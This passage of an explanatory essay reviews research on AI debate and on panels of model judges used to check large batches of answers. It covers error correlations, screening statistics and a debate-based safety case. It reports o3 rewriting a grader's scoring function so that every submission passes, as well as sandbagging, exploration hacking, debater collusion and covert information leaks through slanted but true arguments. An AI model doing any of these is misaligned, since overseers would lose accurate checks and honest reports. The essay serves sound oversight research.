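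These sentence pairs probably make the panel look somewhat worse than it is, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree, and a model that departs from the majority label may have a reasonable interpretation. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on the chatbot responses, so ambiguity can't explain most of the problem.

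*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) used tasks closer to checking a batch. Its 28 models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, programs, and answers that might repeat a common misconception. Each model voted on each item once with random sampling turned off and three times with it on, which gave 174,384 votes.

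Sampling one model repeatedly barely helped. The median correlation between two samples was 1.00, and a majority vote over three samples reduced the average loss, a weighted count of both kinds of error, by only 0.001. But the models returned only a verdict. If a judge reasons at length first, its verdicts presumably vary more between samples, so pooling them may help more.

Models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. This figure isn't directly comparable with Kohli's because it describes underlying scores that are assumed to produce the votes. For judges that are right 80% of the time, it corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.37 between the errors themselves, so the two studies agree quite well. Li and Hai also give a formula for the error that remains after an unlimited number of votes, if all the judges are equally accurate and equally correlated:

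Remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is each judge's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the underlying scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, unlimited judges from different families would raise accuracy from 80% to about 86%, leaving an error of about 14%.

The small models in *SLMJury* were given a reference answer, and combining them into juries helped even less. The best of ten three-model juries barely beat the best single judge, and the worst scored about 0.7 points below it.

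### Judges that talk to each other

Letting judges discuss a case before they vote tends to make their errors more alike. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, had three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. In a control condition, each copy saw only its own previous answer and got the same number of attempts. The researchers tested three models of about eight to ten billion parameters.

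After twelve rounds on questions where the copies had initially disagreed, three copies that had talked were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 votes, compared with between 1.70 and 2.10 for three that had reconsidered alone (the control condition). By then, at least 94% of the discussion groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the control groups.

In the main experiment, which had three rounds, discussion raised accuracy for two of the models by about one percentage point over a vote on the first answers. But it also made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than in the control condition. Groups that started with a 2–1 split and ended in agreement settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model.

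The copies often changed their answers before reasoning about the question. Batra and colleagues took cases in which a copy had changed its answer and made it answer immediately after reading the others' messages. In 49% to 65% of these cases, the copy already gave the answer it later argued for. Without discussion, the range was 13% to 35%. A judge that reads another judge's verdict first may likewise adopt it and then write a justification, in which case its vote adds little evidence.

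As a discussion gets longer, the participants also share more text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Self-Debate* that this makes the participants' answers more correlated, while each further round of criticism adds less. That would explain why accuracy often peaks early and then declines. In *SLMJury*, three judges criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds, and every group did worse than its strongest member alone. The best group, three copies of the same model, scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for that model alone. Mixed groups scored at least 3.3 points below their strongest member.

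Adding another model as a tiebreaker doesn't reliably help either. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three different models discussed 1,754 questions. They ended in a 2–1 split on 686 of them, and the minority was right in 175 of these, about a quarter. A language model that read the discussions and could overturn the majority reversed more right decisions than wrong ones. A small statistical classifier did better, with 81% of its reversals correct. It used features such as whether the minority had kept its position throughout. The researchers tuned its threshold separately for each dataset, so it may do worse on new material. For a batch of answers, it seems safer to send split votes to a person.

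None of these studies tested judged debate. Kohli tested plain judging, as did Li and Hai. Batra and He and their colleagues tested discussion, and *SLMJury* tested both. Judges of a debate might share fewer errors because a critic can point to a specific fault, or they might share more because they all read the same persuasive text. Carro and colleagues did have panels vote on debates, and voting helped human judges but did not significantly help models. The exact correlations probably won't carry over to debate, but there is little reason to expect models to err independently when they judge debates.

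### Playing many copies of a game at once

Complexity theorists have studied a version of this question since the late 1980s. Suppose two cheating players have a 75% chance of fooling a referee in one game. If they play n copies at once, their chance of winning all of them can be much higher than 0.75ⁿ, because they can coordinate their answers across copies.

*Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013) describes an example that Uriel Feige found. A referee sends Alice and Bob one random bit each. Without communicating, each names one of the two players and a bit. They win if they both name the same player and the bit that player received. In a single game, they can agree in advance to name Alice, but Bob must guess her bit, so they win half the time.

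Alice and Bob can win both games more often than the quarter of the time they would if they played each game independently. They agree to name Alice in the first game and Bob in the second. Alice answers both games with the bit she received in the first, and Bob answers both with the bit he received in the second. They win both games when these two bits match, which happens half of the time. That is also their chance of winning a single game, so the second game adds no protection.

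Ran Raz proved in 1998 that the chance of winning every copy nevertheless falls exponentially for any game with two cooperating players, as long as they can't win a single copy with certainty. Holenstein (2006), in *Parallel Repetition*, simplified the proof and gave an explicit bound. If the players win one copy with probability v, and have |A| and |B| possible answers, they win all n copies with probability at most

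(1 − (1 − v)³ / 6000)^(n / log(|A||B|)).

For v = 0.75 and one-bit answers, this bound guarantees a probability below 1% after about 3.5 million copies, whereas 17 independent games would be enough. The constant 6000 is loose, but the bound weakens for longer answers partly because some games do need more copies. Feige and Oleg Verbitsky constructed games in which the number needed grows almost in proportion to the length of the answers. For three or more cooperating players, exponential decline was still a conjecture in general when *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games* (2026) appeared in October.

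The copies also need fresh randomness. Feige and Joe Kilian proved that, under certain conditions, drawing the questions for many copies from a small supply of random bits stops the error from falling. *A No-Go Theorem for Derandomized Parallel Repetition* (2016) extends this limit to other methods.

These players cooperate against the referee, while debaters are supposed to compete, so the results would apply most directly if two copies of a model colluded to fool the judge. For competing players, Gutoski and Watrous (2004) note in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* that repeating a game in succession and taking a majority vote makes the error exponentially small, if the side that should win does so clearly more than half the time. If the repetitions run in parallel, a player may again coordinate its moves across them.

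A unanimous vote provably still works for one class of short games, which allows quantum messages. Suppose an honest player defending a true claim loses a single game at most 1% of the time, and a player defending a false claim wins at most half the time against an honest opponent. If a claim's defender must win all five of five parallel games, the referee rejects at most 5% of true claims and accepts at most about 3% of false ones. The proof works because the honest player plays each game separately, so the dishonest player gains nothing by coordinating across games. Feige and Kilian showed that even games in which competing players take one turn each, at the same time, can settle every problem in PSPACE.

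The theory of parallel repetition is harder when the players have limited computing power. In *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument*, Haitner cites a protocol for such players in which parallel repetition doesn't reduce the error at all. He then proves that, with a slight change to any protocol for such players, repetition does reduce the error.

Every debate should therefore have its own context. Alice and Bob's trick requires each of them to use a bit from one game in the other, which a model can't do if it sees only one debate. Software usually keeps the debates separate anyway, but some ways to save money connect them. A developer might put ten debates in one prompt so that the model reads a long answer only once, give the debaters a shared memory, or show the judge its earlier verdicts.

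Running debates in separate contexts doesn't make their errors independent, because the same model has the same biases in every debate. The theorems also assume that the referee applies its rule correctly, so their guarantees don't cover errors caused by a judge's blind spots.

### Varying the judge and the debate

Switching to a different model helps more than asking the same one again, but models from different developers can still make similar errors. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The three most similar pairs all came from different families, and the closest pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. Taking only the best judge from each of the seven families left 1.93 effective votes. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the full panel raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

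It is therefore better to start with the most accurate judge and choose the second by how rarely it makes the same errors on labelled answers. In Kohli's data, about 200 answers were enough for a stable estimate of the effective number of independent judges. Five judges provided 90% of the independence of all nine, so there is rarely a reason to use more than five.

People may be the most useful addition to a panel of models. Kohli estimates that ten people's labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. However, the comparison favours people because the correct label is defined as the one most of them chose.

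Swapping sides helps reveal a judge's preference for whoever speaks first or last. Two debates in the same order would agree and hide this preference. With one debate in each order, the verdicts conflict, and a person can look at the answer. Finding these conflicts is probably the main use of swapping, since it didn't raise average accuracy in the 2024 tests. When Kohli reversed the order of the labels, the panel was worth 2.15 votes instead of 2.18, so label order wasn't why those models shared errors.

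Running new debates helps more than collecting extra verdicts on one transcript if the outcome depends on what the critic happens to find. No study described here has measured the two effects separately. But in Arcadia Alignment's experiment, averaging over 50 critiques accounted for most of the improvement, which suggests that chance differences between critiques matter. Eight votes on a single critique, as in Google DeepMind's training runs, can't average out those differences.

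### Counting the verdicts

A majority vote can miss a bug that some of the debates expose. Suppose a critic spots a subtle bug in 30% of debates, and the judge accepts the program whenever the critic misses it. Ten fresh debates will expose the bug at least once 97% of the time, but the majority will usually accept the program. Rejecting the program after a single loss would usually catch the bug, but could cause many false alarms. If critics win with a false objection in 3% of debates about sound programs, this rule would reject 26% of sound programs after ten debates.

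A sensible compromise is to show the winning objection to fresh judges, preferably different models, without telling them the earlier verdicts. If they confirm the bug, it doesn't matter that seven other critics missed it. Nobody seems to have tested this rule for judged debate, so it would need its own audit.

Counting votes makes more sense when the debates are all about the same objection, and the number of approvals required should depend on whether it is worse to accept a faulty answer or to reject a sound one. The table below shows the results for five verdicts from a judge that accepts 30% of faulty answers and 95% of sound ones. The last two columns assume that all five verdicts share one outcome half of the time.

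| Approvals needed | Missed faults, independent | False alarms, independent | Missed faults, half shared | False alarms, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16.3% | 0.1% | 23.2% | 2.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 16.5% | 3.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 22.6% | 15.1% | 13.8% |

Requiring unanimous approval nearly eliminates missed faults when verdicts are independent, but when outcomes are shared, raising the requirement from four approvals to five reduces missed faults by only 1.4 percentage points and raises false alarms by about ten points.

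In this example, shared outcomes also make a 4–1 vote for an answer stronger evidence that it is sound than a 5–0 vote, because the disagreement shows that the verdicts were independent. Li and Hai find that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence in their model too, when errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones. In Kohli's data, however, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time and all others 63.1%.

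Li and Hai chose thresholds on half of their items and tested them on the other half. Accounting for how bad missed faults and false alarms each are reduced the loss by about 13% compared with majority voting, even when the calculation treated the votes as independent. Including the measured correlations between votes brought the total reduction to about 16%. Someone without good estimates of these correlations can therefore still get most of the benefit by deciding how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm.

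A majority vote of five can stop once three verdicts agree, which saves money without changing the result. If the verdicts are independent and each is right 80% of the time, collecting them one by one takes 3.6 verdicts on average. Running three debates at once, and two more only if the first three disagree, takes about four debates on average and at most two steps. If all five verdicts must be approvals, the process can stop at the first rejection.

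However, early agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Verdicts agree at least as quickly when the judges have a blind spot as when the answer is easy to judge, so a wrong answer that exploits a blind spot will typically pass after the minimum number of debates. People therefore need to review some unanimous verdicts as well as the split ones.

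## Error rates across a large batch and what a passed check proves

The rule for counting verdicts determines how often a check misses a fault and how often it raises a false alarm. Calculating the results for a batch from these two rates also requires knowing how many of its answers are faulty.

### Why most flagged answers are sound

Suppose 1% of the 100,000 answers are faulty, and the check flags 85% of the faulty answers and 5% of the sound ones. It then flags 850 of the 1,000 faulty answers and 4,950 of the 99,000 sound ones. Only about 15% of the 5,800 flagged answers are faulty, and 150 faulty answers pass.

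In general, the share of flagged answers that are faulty is

p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of all answers that are faulty, c the share of faults the check catches and f the false-alarm rate. The result depends heavily on p, even if the check stays the same:

| Faulty answers in the batch | Flagged answers | Share of flagged answers that are faulty | Faults that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
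| 100 (0.1%) | 5,080 | 1.7% | 15 |
| 1,000 (1%) | 5,800 | 14.7% | 150 |
| 10,000 (10%) | 13,000 | 65.4% | 1,500 |

Tests of debate tend to contain far more faults than a good model's real output. About 26% of the larger Qwen proposer's programs were faulty. After reading the critic's opening, the judge rejected 70% of the faulty programs and 4.6% of the sound ones, so about 84% of its rejections were correct. If only 1% of the programs had been faulty and those two rates had stayed the same, 13% of its rejections would have been correct. The real figure could be even lower, because a proposer that seldom makes mistakes probably makes subtler ones.

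About one in 630 accepted answers is faulty, compared with one in 100 before the check. But discarding all 5,800 flagged answers would waste nearly 5,000 sound ones, and people would need more than 480 hours to read all the flagged answers at five minutes each.

### A screen, a debate and a person

A first screen that uses little compute can reduce this pile. A single judge prompted to be suspicious might catch 95% of the faults and flag 20% of the sound answers. That would make it a very poor final check, but most of the batch would not need a debate. The flagged answers then go to a debate with the same error rates as before, and people read whatever the debate rejects. This assumes that people recognise 95% of the faults they see and wrongly reject 5% of the sound answers.

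| Stage | Answers checked | Answers flagged | Faults among the flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone judge | 100,000 | 20,750 | 950 (5%) |
| Debate | 20,750 | 1,798 | 808 (45%) |
| Person | 1,798 | 817 | 767 (94%) |

The screen has already removed most of the sound answers, so 45% of the debate's rejections are now correct, up from 15%. The debate is no more accurate than before.

At the prices assumed earlier, the three stages cost about $9,800, and 233 faults get through. Debating every answer and having people read all 5,800 rejections would cost about $31,400 and let through about 193. Catching the extra 40 faults would cost roughly $530 each, so the screen is worth using if a missed fault does less damage than that.

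The table assumes that the screen and the debate make unrelated errors, but similar models make related ones. If the debate's errors overlapped with the screen's as much as possible, the debate would reject nearly all the answers it would reject without a screen. It would miss 150 faults and send 5,800 answers to people, and the screen would save only about $1,500 in debate costs. Correlated errors therefore make a screen safer but less useful. A pilot on a few thousand answers would show how much human work the screen removes.

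The best screens probably don't use a language model. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes FALCON, which checks code for security holes by running it on test inputs. It applies fixed rules first and uses a model only in the last stage. On 119 security-critical tasks in five programming languages, the fixed rules alone were right 97.54% of the time. Adding the model raised accuracy to 98.68% and cut false negatives from 2.62% to 0.17%.

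With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the whole sequence cost 8.5 cents per example, compared with 63 cents when the model judged every record of a program's run and $1.23 when it read the source code. These error rates only describe verdicts on inputs whose correct result was already known. A security hole also passes the check if no input triggers it, and stronger attackers with more attempts exposed more kinds of weakness.

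### What a random sample can show

A reviewer might instead check only a random sample. If 1% of the answers are faulty, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty answer, since 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95. At five minutes each, the checks take one person about 25 hours and cost $1,500.

These checks help decide whether to trust the batch as a whole. They would find about three of the 1,000 faults and leave about 997 in place. Finding none would give 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%, which still allows for nearly 1,000 faults. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% at the same confidence level would take 2,995 clean checks. If the batch contains a single disastrous answer, a sample must include 95,000 answers to have a 95% chance of catching it.

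299 checks are enough only if the reviewers notice every fault they come across. If they notice only 80% of them, they need 373.

Sampling works well alongside a full check because it can uncover faults that the judge accepts. After the debates in the first example, 150 faults remain among 94,200 accepted answers, and it would take about 1,900 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Measuring the judge's rate of missed faults this way would take many more. It takes less work to mix a few hundred known faults into the batch and count how many the judge catches. With 200 planted faults and a catch rate of 85%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. The planted faults need to resemble the natural ones, or the estimate will be wrong despite its small standard error.

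An imperfect AI checker can also estimate how common faults are without identifying each one. If f and c are known, the fault rate is

(share flagged − f) / (c − f).

In the example, this gives (5.8% − 5%) / (85% − 5%) = 1%. Hall and Thompson recommend using AI auditors of agent logs in this way. They consider the auditors they tested extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not feasible when it is very important to catch nearly every case.

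The first half of their conclusion needs a qualification when faults are rare. If the true false-alarm rate were 4.5% instead of 5%, the same 5,800 flags would imply a fault rate of 1.6%, and if it were 5.5%, a rate of 0.4%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes about 7,600 sound answers with reliable labels. When 10% of answers are faulty, the same uncertainty matters much less, because the estimate stays between 9.4% and 10.6%.

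Some of the cases in Hall and Thompson's test were easy. In one log, OpenAI's o3 found that it shared a code library with the program grading it and changed the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Every auditor recognised this as reward hacking. The sandbagging cases are less natural, since researchers had typically told the models to sabotage a task and then edited that instruction out of the models' reasoning. Auditors may do worse on a model that hides its abilities without being told to.

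An auditor may also have biases that its false-alarm rate doesn't measure. During its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models are lenient towards other models from the same company. An auditor with either weakness would underestimate misbehaviour no matter how many logs it read.

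### How good lone checkers have become

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well automated checkers find errors in economics papers. Between January and April 2026, they used AI to generate 1,000 papers, each evaluating a public policy, and could not afford to have people review them all. So they created a classification of errors called CRED and built a benchmark that measures recall, the share of known errors a checker detects. The errors can concern any claim with a definite answer, such as where the data came from or what statistical method a paper used.

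Recall was around 30% with the first reasoning models, about 18 months before the paper's September 2026 version. By February 2026, the best models caught five errors in six, and in July, Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% recall. The lowest cost of achieving 50% recall fell by a factor of about 90 within a year, and groups made up largely of open-weight models were highly cost-effective.

In the batch, 99% recall would reduce the missed faults from 150 to ten, but it would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, that share would rise from 15% to 17%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1% for half of the flags to be correct. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision, the share of reported errors that are real, but with an earlier model, Codex 5.5 high, so there is no matching precision figure for the 99% recall.

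The 99% recall also holds only for papers with a single error, and recall is lower when a paper contains several. This matters less when deciding whether to accept a paper, since one detected error is enough to reject it. It matters more if someone corrects that error and publishes the paper without checking it again, so a corrected answer should go back through the whole check.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found that the checkers' confidence scores are too poorly calibrated to show when human review is unnecessary. This is a problem for the plan to have people review only the 2% of answers the judge is least sure about.

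For errors like those in CRED, a critic has little room to improve recall. Debate may still help by reducing false alarms, as it did for the two Opus models, or by catching errors that don't fit any list. The CRED results don't test either possibility, but they do mean a developer should try the newest lone checker before running debates, because even a year-old comparison may be badly out of date.

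### Answers that have been selected to pass

All these calculations assume that nobody selects the answers for their ability to pass. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automated checks on robot control systems, a checker's errors average out when it filters training data or ranks finished candidates, because those candidates were produced without access to its score. But when the score serves as a training reward or decides whether an action may go ahead, the candidates come from a search that can find the inputs the checker gets wrong, so a single rare type of error can make the score unusable.

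A batch check can become such a search by accident. Many systems send a rejected answer back to the proposer for another attempt. Suppose the proposer can't solve the 1,000 questions it got wrong, and each faulty answer has an independent 15% chance of passing. With up to ten attempts per question, about 800 faulty answers will pass, compared with 150 if each question gets one attempt. The judge still catches 85% of faulty answers on each attempt, so testing the judge would not reveal the problem.

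One remedy is to record how many attempts each accepted answer needed and sample more heavily from those that needed several. Another is to have a different judge check the rewritten answers.

### From a score to a safety case

A low error rate on a test doesn't by itself show that a system is safe to use. For that, a developer would need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI research agent that might sabotage the work of the company using it, for instance by producing false results.

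In their scenario, the agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The developers have trained the agent through debate. To show that it is safe, they have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the game, where neither could do much better by changing its policy.
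2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate does not rise past a set limit while the system is in use.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The largest gap in the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The developers would need evidence that the models aren't passing up high rewards. They could keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that she wasn't avoiding better strategies. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees against exploration hacking.

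For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has judges assess each path. Debate has to give nearly the same results as this process, which requires a solution to obfuscated arguments, and the process itself has to reach the truth. It might not, because some truths are only known from experience with many examples, and a false argument may look valid if it uses a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense elsewhere. The judges' systematic errors also have to be small, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts to secure.

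The third claim depends on continued training. The developers use debates to assess every answer and action while the system is in use, and regularly retrain it on the results. Without this, the system could behave well in training and differently afterwards. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, gave an example of how good behaviour can fail to carry over. At DeepMind, he worked on Sparrow, a model that had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

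The fourth claim holds only if the stakes are low, meaning that the largest possible loss from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If a bad answer can cost at most $100 and the developers retrain after every 1,000 answers, they can lose at most $100,000 before they correct the system. If the training objective is also perfect, the total loss compared with an aligned system could grow only with the square root of the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision would shrink.

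Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the system coordinates its remaining errors and places them where they do the most damage. Under that assumption, the risk from the 150 faults that pass depends on what an adversary could do with them. An adversary could probably do little with 150 slightly wrong summaries. But if any one of the faults can install a backdoor in a company's payment system, an error rate of 0.16% does not make the batch safe.

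Buhl and colleagues argue that their research agent meets the low-stakes condition, mainly because it is isolated and often reset. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents must do AI safety research, which is hard to supervise, reliably the first time, because mistakes could be catastrophic. A wrong conclusion about whether the next model is safe causes harm outside the data centre that retraining the agent doesn't undo. Buhl and colleagues would debate each finished paper several times and use it only if it passed every time, but the debates may all miss the same flaw.

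They do not think anyone can make a strong safety case of this kind yet. A developer who checks a batch with existing models has much less evidence for one. Labelled examples give a direct estimate of the error rate, which partly replaces the first two claims, but only for answers that resemble the examples. If the check stays fixed while the answers change, the developer has to keep labelling new samples to know whether the estimate still holds.

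### Yudkowsky and Irving on stronger systems

People disagree about whether anyone could complete such an argument for superintelligent systems. In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligent AI, at the ILIAD III conference. In the exchange, which gustaf (2026) published as *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said he expected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

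Yudkowsky had given his reasons in a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin*, and several apply to debate. People who rate AI output make systematic, predictable errors, so a system trained on their ratings learns those errors too. Setting AIs against each other stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. Two debaters might then act as one agent, and the judge would hear no real opposition. He also argues that alignment has to work on the first critical try, because people may not survive a failure. If so, success in low-stakes settings is weak evidence of success in high-stakes ones.

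The safety case sketch partly answers the first two objections. Debaters could block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong, and judges could have better tools. Colluding debaters would have to pass up reward, since in a zero-sum game Bob gains by exposing Alice's lie. A guarantee that the models aren't passing up reward would therefore rule out this kind of collusion without anyone having to define or detect scheming, but no such guarantee exists yet. The sketch mostly sets the third objection aside by assuming a low-stakes setting and a system that is only slightly superhuman.

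Irving doesn't claim that debate already works for stronger systems. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that none of the methods now in use definitely work at scale. He pointed out that people can debate for hours, whereas models become less accurate after a few turns. He also said there was no good solution to obfuscated arguments. The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October addresses such arguments, but only when they aren't too sensitive to errors. Irving expects behaviour to change as systems go from human level to superintelligence, and all existing data comes from before that change. He would like the leading developers to slow down now.

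Irving is more hopeful because he thinks researchers can study some of the obstacles before they appear in practice. The human debates at OpenAI exposed a series of flaws, and Barnes fixed each one until she reached obfuscated arguments, a problem that is also easy to describe mathematically. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, plans to build mathematical models and run small experiments to show which training methods fail at a given obstacle and which overcome it. AI companies could then test the better methods on their own systems.

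This approach is valuable for ruling out bad methods, but it can't show that the researchers have thought of every obstacle. Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try applies most strongly to the obstacles they miss. The disagreement matters less for a batch of ordinary programs or summaries, because experts can label a sample and people can correct mistakes. It matters a great deal to anyone who treats success on such batches as evidence about much stronger systems.

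### Correct verdicts from a slanted debate

Even if every verdict is correct, the debaters can influence the people who read the debates. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that there are usually many honest ways to win, so a debater can pursue some other aim by choosing which true claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them.

In the expense example, Alice might report the correct total and support it only with true statements, but take all her examples of disallowed claims from one department. The judge will correctly accept the total and may also conclude that this department is dishonest. Bob has no reason to object, because nothing Alice said about the total is wrong.

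Holland and colleagues analyse this mathematically for the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states a probability at each step. If Bob objects, the judge rules against her only if her figure is off by more than a small tolerance. She can therefore shift her figures slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact unrelated to the question, without affecting who wins. The information this reveals at each step grows with the square of the shift, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

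For the most stable calculations, the tolerance is 1/600, or about a sixth of a percentage point. Suppose every true probability is 50% and Alice shifts each one by that amount. After 360,000 steps, someone who saw only the resulting yes-or-no answers, and knew what to look for, could work out a hidden yes-or-no fact with about 98% accuracy. Doubly-efficient debate is meant for very long calculations like this.

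As a partial remedy, Bob can test whether Alice's figures deviate consistently over many steps, and give her less influence if they do. This adds work for the judge. Holland and colleagues say that it limits the strategy they studied but doesn't make transcripts secure in general. Their result is a proof of concept in a mathematical model, so it doesn't show that language models use this strategy or that it would change anyone's mind. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their safety case, where a research paper could mislead through true but badly framed claims, or through many small errors that are harmful only in combination.

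In a large batch, software can limit this influence by recording the verdict and discarding the debate. The people who review rejected answers still need to see some of the argument. They could start with the disputed step and the evidence for it, and read the rest only if they can't decide.
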